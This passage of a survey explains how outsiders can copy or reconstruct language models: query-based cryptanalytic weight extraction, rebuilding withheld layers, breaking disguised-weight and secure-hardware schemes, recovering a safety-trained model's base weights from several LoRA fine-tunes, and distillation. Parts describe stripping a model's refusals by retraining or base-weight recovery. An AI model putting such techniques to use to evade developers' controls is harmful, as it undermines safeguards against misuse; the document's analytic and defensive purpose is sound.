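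Gharami and colleagues report that a six-layer student's hidden vectors were 97.6% similar to the target's and that its perplexity was only 7.3% higher. It is still hard to accept the student as a close copy, because the target's own perplexity was 1,826. That is equivalent, on average, to choosing the next token from 1,826 equally likely ones. A trained language model should do far better on Wikipedia text, so something was probably wrong with the evaluation, and a student can easily get close to such a poor score.

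The paper also gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, which is zero when their probabilities are identical. The six-layer student scored 15.66. Taken at face value, this means that the student matched the target worse than uniform guessing would, since giving equal probability to all 50,257 of DistilGPT-2's tokens would score at most 10.8 nats, the usual unit. Gharami and colleagues may have scaled the figure up, because their training formula multiplies the divergence by another factor. The similarity of the hidden vectors is weak evidence too, because it stayed between 97.3% and 97.7% for every student from four layers to eight, while the divergence fell from 19.3 to 13.9.

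Gharami and colleagues also trained no student without the stolen matrix, so it is unclear whether the matrix helped. If it did, distilGPT-2 would be a favourable case, since its embedding matrix holds nearly half of its weights, compared with 1.5% for the output matrix of Llama 3 70B. They assumed that each query returns more unrounded logits than the model has hidden dimensions, which for distilGPT-2 means at least 769. An attacker limited to the 20 probabilities that a typical API returns would need many more queries.

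A stolen matrix can plausibly help a copier in two ways. It gives a student a head start like the one *GUIDE* measured for a teacher's embedding matrix, which was useful but small. It also reduces the number of API calls needed to collect full sets of probabilities, which are a richer training signal than text. For a model with 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 100,000, Finlayson and colleagues estimate about 800 calls per set instead of 20,000. In both cases, the student would still learn its abilities from the model's outputs rather than the matrix.

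### Recovering every weight from queries

For some small networks, queries alone are enough to recover all the weights. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated the weights as a secret key and the network as a cipher to break. Their networks used the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Consider a network with a single unit:

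f(x, y) = 3 × max(0, 2x − y + 1)

The output is flat where 2x − y + 1 is negative. Where that expression is positive, the output rises by 6 for each step in x and falls by 3 for each step in y. An attacker who queries nearby points can find the line where the slope changes. The change in slope, (6, −3), is proportional to the unit's weights, (2, −1), and the position of the line gives the remaining constant.

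In a larger network many units contribute to the slope at once. A change in slope then reveals a unit's weights only up to their sign, because max(0, u) and max(0, −u) bend the same way at u = 0. Once the attacker knows the signs in the first layer, they can calculate its outputs and attack the second layer the same way. With the 2020 method, the time needed to find the signs grew exponentially with the size of the layer. In 2024 Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a much faster method and extracted a network with 1.2 million weights.

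More recent attacks need less information. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, recovered trained image classifiers using only the label each classifier chose for an input. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The classifiers were tiny, with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each, or roughly 14,000 weights if they take the standard 784-pixel images. The team tested only the sign recovery step on a wider network, with 128 units per layer, and got 506 of 510 signs right.

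Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons in 2024 why such attacks did not work on language models:

- The input is made of tokens, so an attacker can't shift it by a tiny amount to measure a slope. Nothing lies a thousandth of the way from "dog" to "cat".
- Most language models use smooth functions instead of ReLU, and these have no sharp bends to find.
- Attention, normalization and the additions between layers had no counterpart in the networks that earlier attacks had broken.
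- The models are far larger. Llama 3 70B has about 58,000 times as many weights as the network with 1.2 million.
- APIs return rounded numbers.

Research in 2026 has weakened the second and third of these. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) found that smooth functions alone do not protect a network, because they still curve and their curvature depends on the weights. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) applied this to the feed-forward blocks of real language models. The method estimates the curvature from groups of nearby queries to find the directions of some of the weights, then compares the outputs for x and −x to work out their sizes and signs.

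The recovered versions of blocks from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models had a median output error below 1% when the blocks were computed at high precision, although the tests on Qwen and Llama covered only part of each block's inputs or outputs. At the lower precisions that deployed models often use, the median error was between 0.3% and 4.6%, and no recovered block matched every stored weight.

Attention in its simplest form is surprisingly easy to recover. An attention head gives each position a score, uses a softmax to turn the scores into shares that add up to one, and averages the positions' values using those shares. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) first query a single head with one vector at a time. That vector's share must be one, so they can work out the weights that determine values from the output. They then use queries with two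 vectors to find how the head divides its attention between them, and inverting the softmax gives a simple equation for the remaining weights. With vectors of length d, the attack needs about d² queries, or about 17 million for a length of 4,096.

Real models run many heads in parallel, and Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that queries can't always separate them. For example, if two heads distribute their attention identically, only the sum of their values affects the output, so a copier needs only that sum. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, merge such heads and recover everything that affects the output, using 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries for H distinct heads and vectors of length d. With 32 heads and vectors of length 4,096, that is about 2.1 billion queries. They extend the method to a one-layer transformer, under additional conditions on its weights.

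In all the attacks on transformer parts, the attacker chooses the exact input vectors and reads the part's output directly. In a complete model, the attacker chooses tokens, earlier layers determine what reaches a given block, and later layers transform the block's output before the attacker sees it. Shi and Fu state that getting a block's responses from the model's final outputs "remains unsolved". Errors would also build up from layer to layer, and an error of a few per cent in one block could ruin a copy with dozens of blocks.

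Khilar argues that recovering the layers below the last one is impossible in principle, because different inner layers can produce identical outputs. In one toy model, the inputs to a layer occupied only 8 of 64 dimensions, so 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one of its matrices had no effect on any output. Those weights cannot be recovered exactly, but a working copy does not need their original values. The share of such weights is also likely to be much smaller in a real model if GPT-2 Small is typical, since it uses 757 of its 768 dimensions at the last layer. The practical obstacles of access, precision and scale are therefore better reasons to doubt that queries will soon yield a whole language model.

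*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) describes two cases in which an outsider might be able to query a block directly: when a provider splits a model between machines, and when it offers the model's parts as separate modules. In small image-recognition transformers, 8,193 queries to a feed-forward block were enough to recover the directions of its first set of weights with an average alignment above 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Hasan and Vassilev used further queries to fit the block's other weights, then put the copy into the model, which gave the same answer as the original on more than 92% of images. Rounding the outputs or adding noise disrupted the attack, but spacing the queries further apart restored the alignment to about 0.91. A customer who uses split inference already sends vectors to the provider's layers and receives vectors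 back. But in the Mistral 7B design those vectors pass through 28 layers, and these attacks have so far worked on only one block at a time.

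## If most layers are released, can the missing ones be rebuilt?

Someone who holds most of a model's layers has an easier task rebuilding it than someone who can only query it. They need only replacement layers that work with the ones they have, not the original weights. How closely the rebuilt model matches the original depends on which layers are missing and what the attacker starts from.

The developer could run the missing layers on its own server, as in split inference, or on the customer's premises inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that hides code and data even from the machine's owner. In both cases the customer can use the complete model, including any dangerous abilities it has, but only while the missing layers keep running. A customer who rebuilt those layers could run the model without the developer and share it with others.

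Developers shield only part of a model because secure hardware is slow and has little memory. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes running an entire state-of-the-art language model on such hardware as impractical. Newer processors, including some of Nvidia's, are starting to remove this limit but are not yet widely available.

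### First layers or last layers

Huang and colleagues tested their attack, which replaces the missing layers with randomly initialized ones, on five open models with 1.3 to 70 billion weights. They trained each copy on the original model's answers to about 51,000 prompts, half of them practice questions for MMLU and half general instructions.

They compared each copy with its original on sixteen benchmarks covering commonsense reasoning, reading, factual knowledge, code, mathematics and general ability. The table gives the average distillation ratio (the copy's score as a share of the original's) for four of the models. DarkneTZ, an earlier scheme, withholds only the last layer. Huang and colleagues' scheme, SOLID, withholds the first two layers of Llama2-70B and Phi-2 and the first layer of the other two models. SAP-DP releases the first six layers, withholds the rest and adds noise to the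 outputs.

| Withheld part | Llama2-70B | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 77.9% | 86.5% | 73.7% | 88.9% |
| First layer or two (SOLID) | 21.9% | 25.3% | 22.5% | 23.9% |
| All but the first six layers (SAP-DP) | 21.8% | 24.4% | 22.4% | 22.3% |
| Everything | 22.8% | 25.9% | 22.8% | 22.4% |

Withholding the last layer clearly fails to prevent rebuilding. With that layer withheld from Llama2-7B, raising the number of training examples from 51,000 to 500,000 lifted the copy's ratio from 86.5% to 96.9%. When the first layer was withheld instead, the same increase raised the ratio only from 25.3% to 25.8%.

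The position of the withheld layers matters more than their number. With two layers of Llama2-70B withheld, the rebuilt copy reached 74.9% when they were the last two and 21.7% when they were the first two. Huang and colleagues give the share of this model's weights that SOLID withholds as 1.25% in their text and 2.5% in their table. The table must be right, since two of 80 layers is 2.5%.

One plausible reason is that a model has nearly finished its prediction by the last few layers, which is why the logit lens can decode a prediction from them. An attacker missing only the last layer starts with a model that almost works. If the first layers are missing instead, every later layer receives input unlike any it was trained on.

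### What a ratio of 22% means

A copy that had learned nothing would still get a ratio well above zero, because eight of the sixteen benchmarks are multiple-choice. A copy of Llama2-70B that guessed on those eight and scored zero on the rest would average about 23%. The copies at 21.9% and 22.8% are therefore no better than guessing. The copy at 77.9% closes about 71% of the gap between guessing and the original.

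The scores behind the averages, here for Llama2-70B with two layers withheld from either end, show this more clearly.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Original | Copy without last two layers | Copy without first two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning, two options) | 50 | 80.7 | 79.1 | 50.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, four options) | 25 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 23.2 |
| TriviaQA (facts, open answers) | 0 | 73.5 | 52.7 | 0.0 |
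| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0 | 53.2 | 27.8 | 0.0 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 0 | 25.0 | 13.4 | 0.0 |

The copy without the last two layers matched the original on multiple-choice tests but lost almost half of its ability in mathematics and code. The average ratio of 75% hides this difference, which matters for dangerous capability because writing a working cyberattack is more like writing code than answering multiple-choice questions. The MMLU score also overstates the copy's ability, because the attacker had trained it on practice questions for that test. A copy of Llama2-7B without its last layer even beat the original on MMLU, with a ratio of 110%.

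The SOLID results show that one kind of attack failed, using fairly little training. Huang and colleagues cut each example off at 512 tokens, so 51,000 examples contain at most 26 million tokens, whereas Meta pretrained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion. With 128 examples per update and three passes through the data, the Llama2-70B copy received only about 1,200 updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, came from a recipe for fine-tuning layers that already work, but new layers usually need larger updates and many more of them.

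The comparison with withholding every layer has the same weakness. An attacker who had none of the layers would fine-tune an open model on the original's answers, and that copy would score far above guessing. SOLID is as safe as full secrecy only against an attacker who instead trains a 70-billion-weight model from random numbers on 51,000 examples.

The failure of a second attack is better evidence for SOLID because the replacement layers got a direct training signal, with no other layers in between. Huang and colleagues trained these layers alone to reproduce the vectors that the withheld layers output. They used a larger learning rate and thirty passes through the data, or nearly 48,000 updates, but the Llama2-70B copy still reached only 22.4%.

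SOLID chooses how many layers to withhold without running any attack. It fills the first layer with random weights, measures how badly the model then predicts text, and withholds further layers until the error is within 5% of an entirely random model's. The argument for this shortcut is that training changes a large model's weights very little. That is reasonable for a short attack, but it may not hold if an attacker has the budget to train for longer.

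### The transition-layer theorem

Huang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for withholding early layers. They consider a simplified model in which each layer only adds a weighted average of all positions' vectors to each position's vector. Repeated averaging makes the vectors more alike.

The vectors can be divided into a part that all positions share and the differences between positions. According to the proof, each layer doubles the shared part and multiplies the differences by at most 1 + β, where β is below 1 and depends on the size of the attention weights. If β is 0.5, the differences shrink by at least a quarter relative to the shared part at each layer. After 80 layers, they are at most about a ten-billionth of their original relative size. The model then has practically the same vector at every position and can't distinguish one word from another.

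A text escapes this collapse only if its shared part is exactly zero. A replacement layer with slightly wrong weights would almost certainly upset that balance, and the layers after it would amplify the error. An error in an early layer has many layers in which to grow, and one near the end has few. The dividing point, which Huang and colleagues call the transition layer, lies at a fraction

α* = log₂(2 / (1 + β))

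of the model's depth. For β = 0.5 this is about 42%, or the 33rd of 80 layers.

The theorem explains little about real models, because the same growth rates apply to the original. Almost any text has a shared part that isn't exactly zero, so the intact simplified model would collapse too. The argument distinguishes a working original from a broken copy only for inputs whose shared part is exactly zero.

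The theorem's other assumptions are also far from practice. It assumes infinitely many layers, so any error in an early replacement, however small, ruins the output. In a model with 80 layers, a nearly correct replacement would damage the output only slightly. The simplified layers also have no feed-forward blocks, which hold most of the weights in an ordinary layer. Finally, the theorem keeps the released layers fixed, although the main attack retrains them.

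The experiments found transitions, but in very different places. In Llama2-7B, copies stayed near 20% when the missing layer came before about the 14th of 32, and did better when it came later. In Mistral-7B, the change came at the 24th of 32 layers. In Phi-2 and Phi-1.5, only withholding the first pair of layers protected the model. In OPT-350M, an older and much smaller model, withholding the middle layers gave the best protection. Nobody can predict these positions from the theorem without first working out β, so a developer would have to test each model separately.

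### Starting from something better than random weights

Random replacement layers are a poor starting point. Each layer adds something to the vector it receives, so an attacker could begin with a replacement that adds nothing, or with a copy of the nearest released layer. For many models, the matching layers from a published base model would be even better. Huang and colleagues used the chat version of Llama2-70B, for example, and Meta has also published the base model it was trained from. If the chat model's first two layers were secret, an attacker could insert the base model's first two and train from there.

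This would probably work well, because post-training tends not to change where a model stores its knowledge, as Du and colleagues found for a small Llama model. Huang and colleagues did not try it, so their results apply best to a developer whose base model is secret and has no closely related public model.

*Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on text classifiers that combined a public encoder, BERT, with a private final layer that the attacker could only query. If the owner left BERT unchanged, the attacker could calculate the exact vector entering the private layer for any text, and so solve for the layer without the ambiguity that remains when only logits are known. With at most 1,536 queries, twice the length of BERT's vectors, the attack produced copies that agreed with the original on every test input.

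When the owner had fine-tuned BERT along with the final layer, the attacker's vectors were only approximate. The calculation then worked moderately well for classifying sentiment and poorly for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues got better results by first training a copy of the fine-tuned encoder, starting from public BERT, then solving for the final layer. With enough queries, the resulting model agreed with the original up to 4% more often than one built by training alone.

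A small missing piece can be easy to learn, even starting from random weights. Folkerts and Tsoutsos, in *Testing Robustness of Homomorphically Encrypted Split Model LLMs*, studied a design that gives the user all of GPT-2 Small except one attention head. The user sends the head's encrypted input to a server and gets back an encrypted output, so the server never sees the user's text. But the user can choose any input to the head and see its output.

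Folkerts and Tsoutsos sent random inputs and trained a replacement head on the replies. With 50,000 queries the mean squared error was 0.0018, which they attribute to the server's rounding, and with 1,000 queries it was 0.0020. Even 1,000 replies gave the attacker plenty of information, because they contain 512,000 numbers and the head has only about 147,000 weights.

Huang and colleagues' attacker also saw the withheld layers' output vectors, but failed to reproduce two layers of Llama2-70B. Those layers contain about 1.7 billion weights, roughly 12,000 times as many as the GPT-2 head. The attacker also used ordinary text instead of freely chosen vectors. The two results are compatible and suggest that the size of the withheld part matters as well as its position. In Llama2-7B, withholding one small matrix from the first layer left a copy at about 85%, while withholding the whole layer reduced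 it to 22%.

### Changing a model without rebuilding it

A customer who can't rebuild the missing layers can still change how the model behaves by fine-tuning the released ones, which SOLID is meant to allow. After fine-tuning for mathematics, Llama2-70B scored 62.4 with its first two layers withheld and 64.1 with every layer open to training. On legal tasks, the scores were 93.9 and 94.2.

If a customer can teach the model law this easily, they can probably also train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Huang and colleagues did not test this, but nothing in the design prevents it. The withheld layers only turn text into early hidden representations, and the customer can retrain all the later layers, which turn those representations into a response. Withholding early layers may therefore protect a developer's investment but not the public from misuse. The developer's remaining safeguard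 is to switch off the withheld layers, which is easier when they run on its own server than in hardware on the customer's premises.

### Disguising the weights

Another approach gives the customer every weight in disguised form. These schemes aim to hide the original weight values while leaving all of the model's abilities usable, unlike releases that lock certain abilities behind a key.

Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Taylor Unswift*, propose a disguise called TaylorMLP for the feed-forward blocks. Part of such a block applies a smooth function Act to a number z plus a constant b, and multiplies the result by a weight w:

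w × Act(z + b)

Near a chosen point z₀, a Taylor series approximates the smooth function by a sum of powers:

Act(z + b) ≈ a₀ + a₁(z − z₀) + a₂(z − z₀)² + …

The developer publishes the products w × a₀, w × a₁, w × a₂ and so on, and keeps w and b secret. The customer can add up the series to get almost the original answer. Using more terms makes the answer more accurate but takes longer. With a series up to the fourth power, Llama-3-8B averaged 44.0% on four tests, the same as the original, but took 4.3 times as long per token.

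Wang and colleagues present the delay as a benefit because it discourages unauthorized large-scale use. A customer who wants a fast model must ask the developer for the real weights. But the delay does little to prevent severe misuse, since someone who wants instructions for a weapon can wait four or even ten times as long for an answer.

*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the weights were easy to recover from the published numbers, although Wang and colleagues had also written that this was infeasible. Every published product for a weight contains that weight, so comparing the products isolates it. Yang and colleagues recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the disguised weights in six models with 125 million to 13 billion weights, counting a weight as recovered if the error was below 1%. The largest model took less than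 ten minutes on a computer without a graphics processor and cost an estimated $0.22.

TaylorMLP's designers tested whether an attacker could restore the model by training, and the attempt failed badly. They did not consider that someone might solve for the weights directly. Yang and colleagues therefore want designers of future schemes to state exactly what an attacker must be unable to do and to prove it from accepted assumptions, as cryptographers do. They also point out that disguising the weights can't stop a holder with enough computing power, who can always train a faster student on the slow model's answers.

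### Secure hardware with disguised weights

In other schemes, an ordinary graphics processor does the heavy multiplications with disguised weights, and secure hardware corrects the results. This correction has to take much less computation than the original multiplication, or using the graphics processor would save no work. This limits designers to simple disguises such as shuffling the columns of a weight matrix, rescaling them, changing a few entries, or adding a pattern built from a few vectors.

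Zhou, Li and colleagues show in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) that these disguises, even when combined, hide little about the directions of a matrix's columns. If each column is an arrow, shuffling changes the order of the arrows and rescaling changes their lengths, but neither changes their directions. The added noise affects only a few entries or dimensions, so it leaves the directions mostly intact. The researchers' attack recovers the directions, then compares them with a public base model to restore the columns' order and approximate lengths.

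Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on four models with up to 1.5 billion weights. The models' owners had supposedly fine-tuned them in secret from public base models. The attacker also had up to 1% of the usual training data for each task. The table gives average accuracy over ten combinations of model and classification task.

| What the attacker starts from | Average accuracy after fine-tuning |
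|---|---|
| Disguised weights, used as they are | about 40% |
| Public base model alone | 62.5% |
| Weights recovered by the attack | about 90% |
| The real weights | 91.1% |

Training the disguised weights directly gives worse results than not using them at all, which may be why these schemes looked safe. The table also shows that, with so little training data, the related public base model left a large gap on its own, and adding the disguised weights closed nearly all of it. With more data, the base model would presumably have closed more of the gap by itself. The tasks were simple classification, so the figures don't show how well a copy would write code or answer long questions.

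Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise that mixes rows and columns together. It reduced the attacker's average accuracy to 62.2%, about the same as with the public base alone. They tested it only against their existing attack, without adapting that attack to the new disguise, and do not claim it is secure in general.

Saini and colleagues attack a different weakness, and they don't need a public base model. In the designs they study, the secure hardware adds random noise to its data before sending it to the graphics processor, and later subtracts the noise's effect. Calculating that effect for fresh noise would take a full multiplication inside the slow secure hardware, so designers prepare a few noise vectors in advance and mix them in new proportions each time.

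The mixtures look random but always lie in a space with only a few dimensions. An observer who collects enough of them can identify that space, much as outsiders can find a model's hidden dimension from its logits. Saini and colleagues used this to recover the secrets protecting one layer of Llama-3 8B in about six minutes, and report that the attack scales to models with 405 billion weights. Some related systems use prepared vectors to check that the graphics processor has computed correctly, and the same weakness let the team evade those checks.

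Both of the attacked designs gave up security for speed, which is a reason to expect better protection from secure hardware that can hold an entire model. Such hardware would still have to withstand physical attacks, which Zhou's and Saini's teams both excluded.

### Several versions of the same model

Several of the schemes Zhou and colleagues examined change the disguise regularly so an attacker can't study one version for long. But the underlying weights stay the same, and the attack can remove the added noise by comparing only four differently disguised versions.

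The same principle can expose a base model that its developer never published. Suppose a developer keeps the base model secret but releases several fine-tuned versions, for example one for medicine, one for law and one for general chat. Each released weight matrix is the secret matrix plus a change:

W₁ = W + M₁, W₂ = W + M₂, W₃ = W + M₃

If fine-tuning could change the secret matrix W in any way, nobody could separate the changes from W. But many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts each change to a simple pattern. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a LoRA change of rank 16 is the product of two thin matrices that together contain 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Subtracting one fine-tuned version, W₂, from another, W₁, removes W and leaves M₁ − M₂, the difference between their changes, but that difference isn't enough to work out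 each change separately. A third version makes this possible if the changes are simple enough and sufficiently different.

*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) turned this idea into a practical method. The method alternates between estimating the shared matrix and estimating each version's change to it until the estimates are consistent. From a small number of LoRA fine-tunes, it recovered the original weights of a Stable Diffusion image generator and of a Mistral language model that had undergone safety training.

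The recovered model predates the fine-tuning, so it lacks any refusals the fine-tuning added. Anyone with a released version could also try to remove its refusals by further training, but recovery restores the base model itself, including abilities that fine-tuning may have weakened. A developer can avoid the problem by releasing only one version, or by fine-tuning all the weights without limiting the rank of the changes, since the method depends on low-rank changes.

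## How much of a teacher's general ability does a distilled student gain?

A distilled student can be any base model, of any size and design, that learns from the teacher's outputs, so distillation requires none of the teacher's layers. The three main ways to distill a model require different amounts of access to the teacher.

### Three ways to learn from a teacher

Suppose a teacher is given the text "The cat slept on the" and assigns a probability of 0.7 to "sofa", 0.2 to "mat" and 0.1 to "roof". The untrained student assigns each word a probability of one third.

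The first method trains the student to match all three numbers. If p(i) is the teacher's probability for token i and q(i) is the student's, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

loss = Σ p(i) × log(p(i) / q(i))

Here it is about 0.30. A training step changes each of the student's logits in proportion to p(i) − q(i), which is +0.37 for "sofa", −0.13 for "mat" and −0.23 for "roof". The student learns from a single example that "sofa" is the best choice and that "mat" is a better second choice than "roof".

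The second method trains the student on text that the teacher has written. The loss for each token y in that text is

loss = −log q(y)

If the teacher picks "sofa", the changes are proportional to +0.67 for "sofa" and −0.33 for each of the other two words, so the student learns nothing about whether "mat" is better than "roof". Three times in ten the teacher picks one of the other two words, and the step lowers the student's probability of "sofa". Averaged over many samples, the steps equal those of the first method, but a given context rarely appears more than once in the training data. Estimating the probability of "roof" with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 900 samples of the next word in this one context.

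In the third method, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. For each token y that the student picks,

loss = log q(y) − log p(y)

In on-policy distillation, the student writes text and the teacher scores its word choices. For example, the student loses 1.20 for picking "roof" and gains 0.74 for picking "sofa". A student trained only on its teacher's text may never have practised recovering from a mistake, because a good teacher makes few. When the student writes the text, the teacher's scores cover the mistakes the student makes.

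| Method | Text the student trains on | What the copier needs from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Any text | Probabilities for every token, or at least the likeliest ones |
| Training on sampled text | The teacher's answers | The answers alone |
| On-policy distillation | The student's own answers | The teacher's probability for each token the student chose |

A company distilling its own model can use all three methods, while outsiders mostly depend on the second. Probability matching is partly possible through some APIs, because the 20 probabilities they return usually cover most of the total. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026), an analysis by Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, slightly overstates the difficulty by calling it impossible. Matching is simplest when both models split text into the same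 tokens. The forum post *Thoughts on knowledge distillation* describes this as a serious constraint on which models can be paired, though researchers have found ways to translate between vocabularies.

### From copying style to copying mathematics

Early models trained to imitate ChatGPT seemed more capable than they were. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters judged about 70% of the students' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But in automatic tests, the students had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that were rare in their training data. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style, which impressed raters who didn't check the facts.

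Gudibande and colleagues found that adding more imitation data helped much less than starting from a better base model. The main exception was narrow imitation, where students trained on ChatGPT's answers to factual questions improved substantially on similar questions.

In January 2025 DeepSeek got much better results on mathematics by fine-tuning smaller open models on the output of its model R1. It had trained R1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The students themselves got no reinforcement learning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 had 1.5 to 32 billion weights and trained on about 800,000 samples.

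*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the largest Qwen student with a model that started from the same 32-billion-weight base but was trained by reinforcement learning instead of learning from R1. R1 has 671 billion weights, about 20 times as many as the student. AIME is an American mathematics contest for strong school students, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

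| Test | Direct reinforcement learning | Student of R1 | R1 | Student's distillation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 0.91 |
| MATH | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 0.97 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 0.87 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 | 0.87 |

The student scored 25.6 points higher than the other model on AIME and 17 points higher in programming. Its lead on MATH was small because both models scored close to the maximum.

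Several differences could explain why R1's students did so much better than ChatGPT's imitators. R1's answers include long reasoning traces, which give a student examples of trying an approach, checking it and starting again, whereas ChatGPT's answers mostly gave the result and a brief explanation. DeepSeek concentrated on problems with checkable answers and discarded many wrong attempts. The base models of 2025 had also been pretrained on far more mathematics. If later training mostly makes existing abilities easier to reach, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues found for some tasks, then 800,000 examples could produce a large improvement.

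Memorized contest problems are also unlikely to explain a student's scores, because DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight student did almost as well on a contest held a year after its release. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested this student on eight mathematics contests, two of them held in 2026. The student scored 43.1% on AIME 2026 and 46.5% on AIME 2024. Its average over all eight was 33.7%, compared with 0.8% for its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The base model's score probably understates its ability, because base models often fail to give an answer in the required form. A Qwen2.5 model of the same size with ordinary post-training is a fairer starting point. It averaged 6.9%, about 27 points below the student.

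### Distillation or reinforcement learning?

Distillation's advantage over direct reinforcement learning depends on how good the reinforcement learning is. *DAPO* (2025) started from the same 32-billion-weight Qwen base as DeepSeek. A simple reinforcement learning method scored 30% on AIME 2024, and a series of improvements raised this to 50%, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek's reinforcement learning took to reach 47%. DeepSeek's distilled student still scored more than 22 points higher.

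*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite ranking. On its tests, the model trained with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, averaged 93.6% and beat a distilled student with the same base model. The high scores show that these tests were much easier than AIME, and this student had not trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 samples. The reinforcement learning method mattered here too, since a different one averaged only 85.1%. So neither distillation nor reinforcement learning is always better, and a copier with a small or poorly chosen set of answers may do better with reinforcement learning.

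The two approaches also work well together. In the tests on eight contests, Qwen3-4B averaged 17.8% at first. Fine-tuning on mathematics raised the average to 36.0%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 44.7%. But Alibaba had already distilled Qwen3-4B from larger Qwen models, according to its technical report, so reinforcement learning was improving an existing student.

By 2026 it had become common to train a student on a teacher's answers first and use reinforcement learning afterwards. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, describes a teacher's answers as useful for a "cold start". Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that a model already sometimes achieves, and a model trained on good answers succeeds often enough to begin. The large gains then come from training on the model's own attempts. The essay adds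 that a developer can do without the teacher, though less efficiently, by sampling many answers from its own model and keeping the best.

*DeepSeek-R1* supports that last point. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which then developed advanced reasoning strategies. Qwen2-Math-7B came out before OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, so its training data couldn't have contained that model's traces.

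### What limits the gain

Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained many teachers and students to find out how these limits interact. Their formula has the form

L(student) = L(teacher) + G × (A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ)ᶜ

L is the loss in predicting ordinary text, so lower is better. N is the number of weights in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, a, b and c are constants the team estimated from its experiments. As N and D grow, the last term shrinks and the student's loss approaches its teacher's. The teacher's size doesn't appear in the formula because it matters only through its effect on the teacher's loss.

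The factor G grows as the teacher improves, and this can outweigh the benefit of a lower teacher loss, so beyond some point a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only up to a certain amount of computing power, which is higher for larger students. Training a teacher just to produce one student is generally not worthwhile, but someone copying an existing commercial model avoids that expense.

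The formula describes students trained to match the teacher's full probabilities on ordinary text. It can't predict how well a student will solve contest problems after training on reasoning traces, but the R1 students show a similar pattern with size. DeepSeek reports AIME 2024 scores of 28.9 for the student with 1.5 billion weights, 55.5 for 7 billion, 69.7 for 14 billion and 72.6 for 32 billion. Going from 7 to 14 billion weights added about 14 points, but going from 14 to 32 billion added only about 3.

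The base model matters too. DeepSeek's student based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.4, about 5 points below the slightly smaller Qwen student, whose base model Alibaba had built for mathematics.

Students gain most on the kind of task in their training data, as shown by Gudibande's results on factual questions and the losses of Tamber's copied encoders on biomedical tasks. The choice of prompts therefore matters, and Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026) that collecting good ones is now often the hardest part. He thinks a frontier model's answers are most useful to a lab entering a field where it is weak, such as research-level physics, and that a long process of filtering and reinforcement learning must follow.

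Lambert also reports that the teams behind the leading open collections of reasoning traces have struggled to use the strongest teachers. A smaller model often teaches better. The capacity gap may be one reason, but traces that are hard to follow or unlike the student's own style could have the same effect.

A student can surpass its teacher, because it can keep improving by other means. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which at one point outperformed the larger Claude Opus. He attributes much of this to distillation from Opus inside the company, but offers no evidence.

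### Students that copy mistakes

A distilled student's gains can be wrongly credited to its teacher. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) used more than 4,000 small models, trained on images, sounds and text, to separate the teacher's contribution from other causes. Most of the students had the same design and starting weights as the teacher, so they could have copied it exactly. The students were trained both to match the teacher's probabilities and to give the correct answers.

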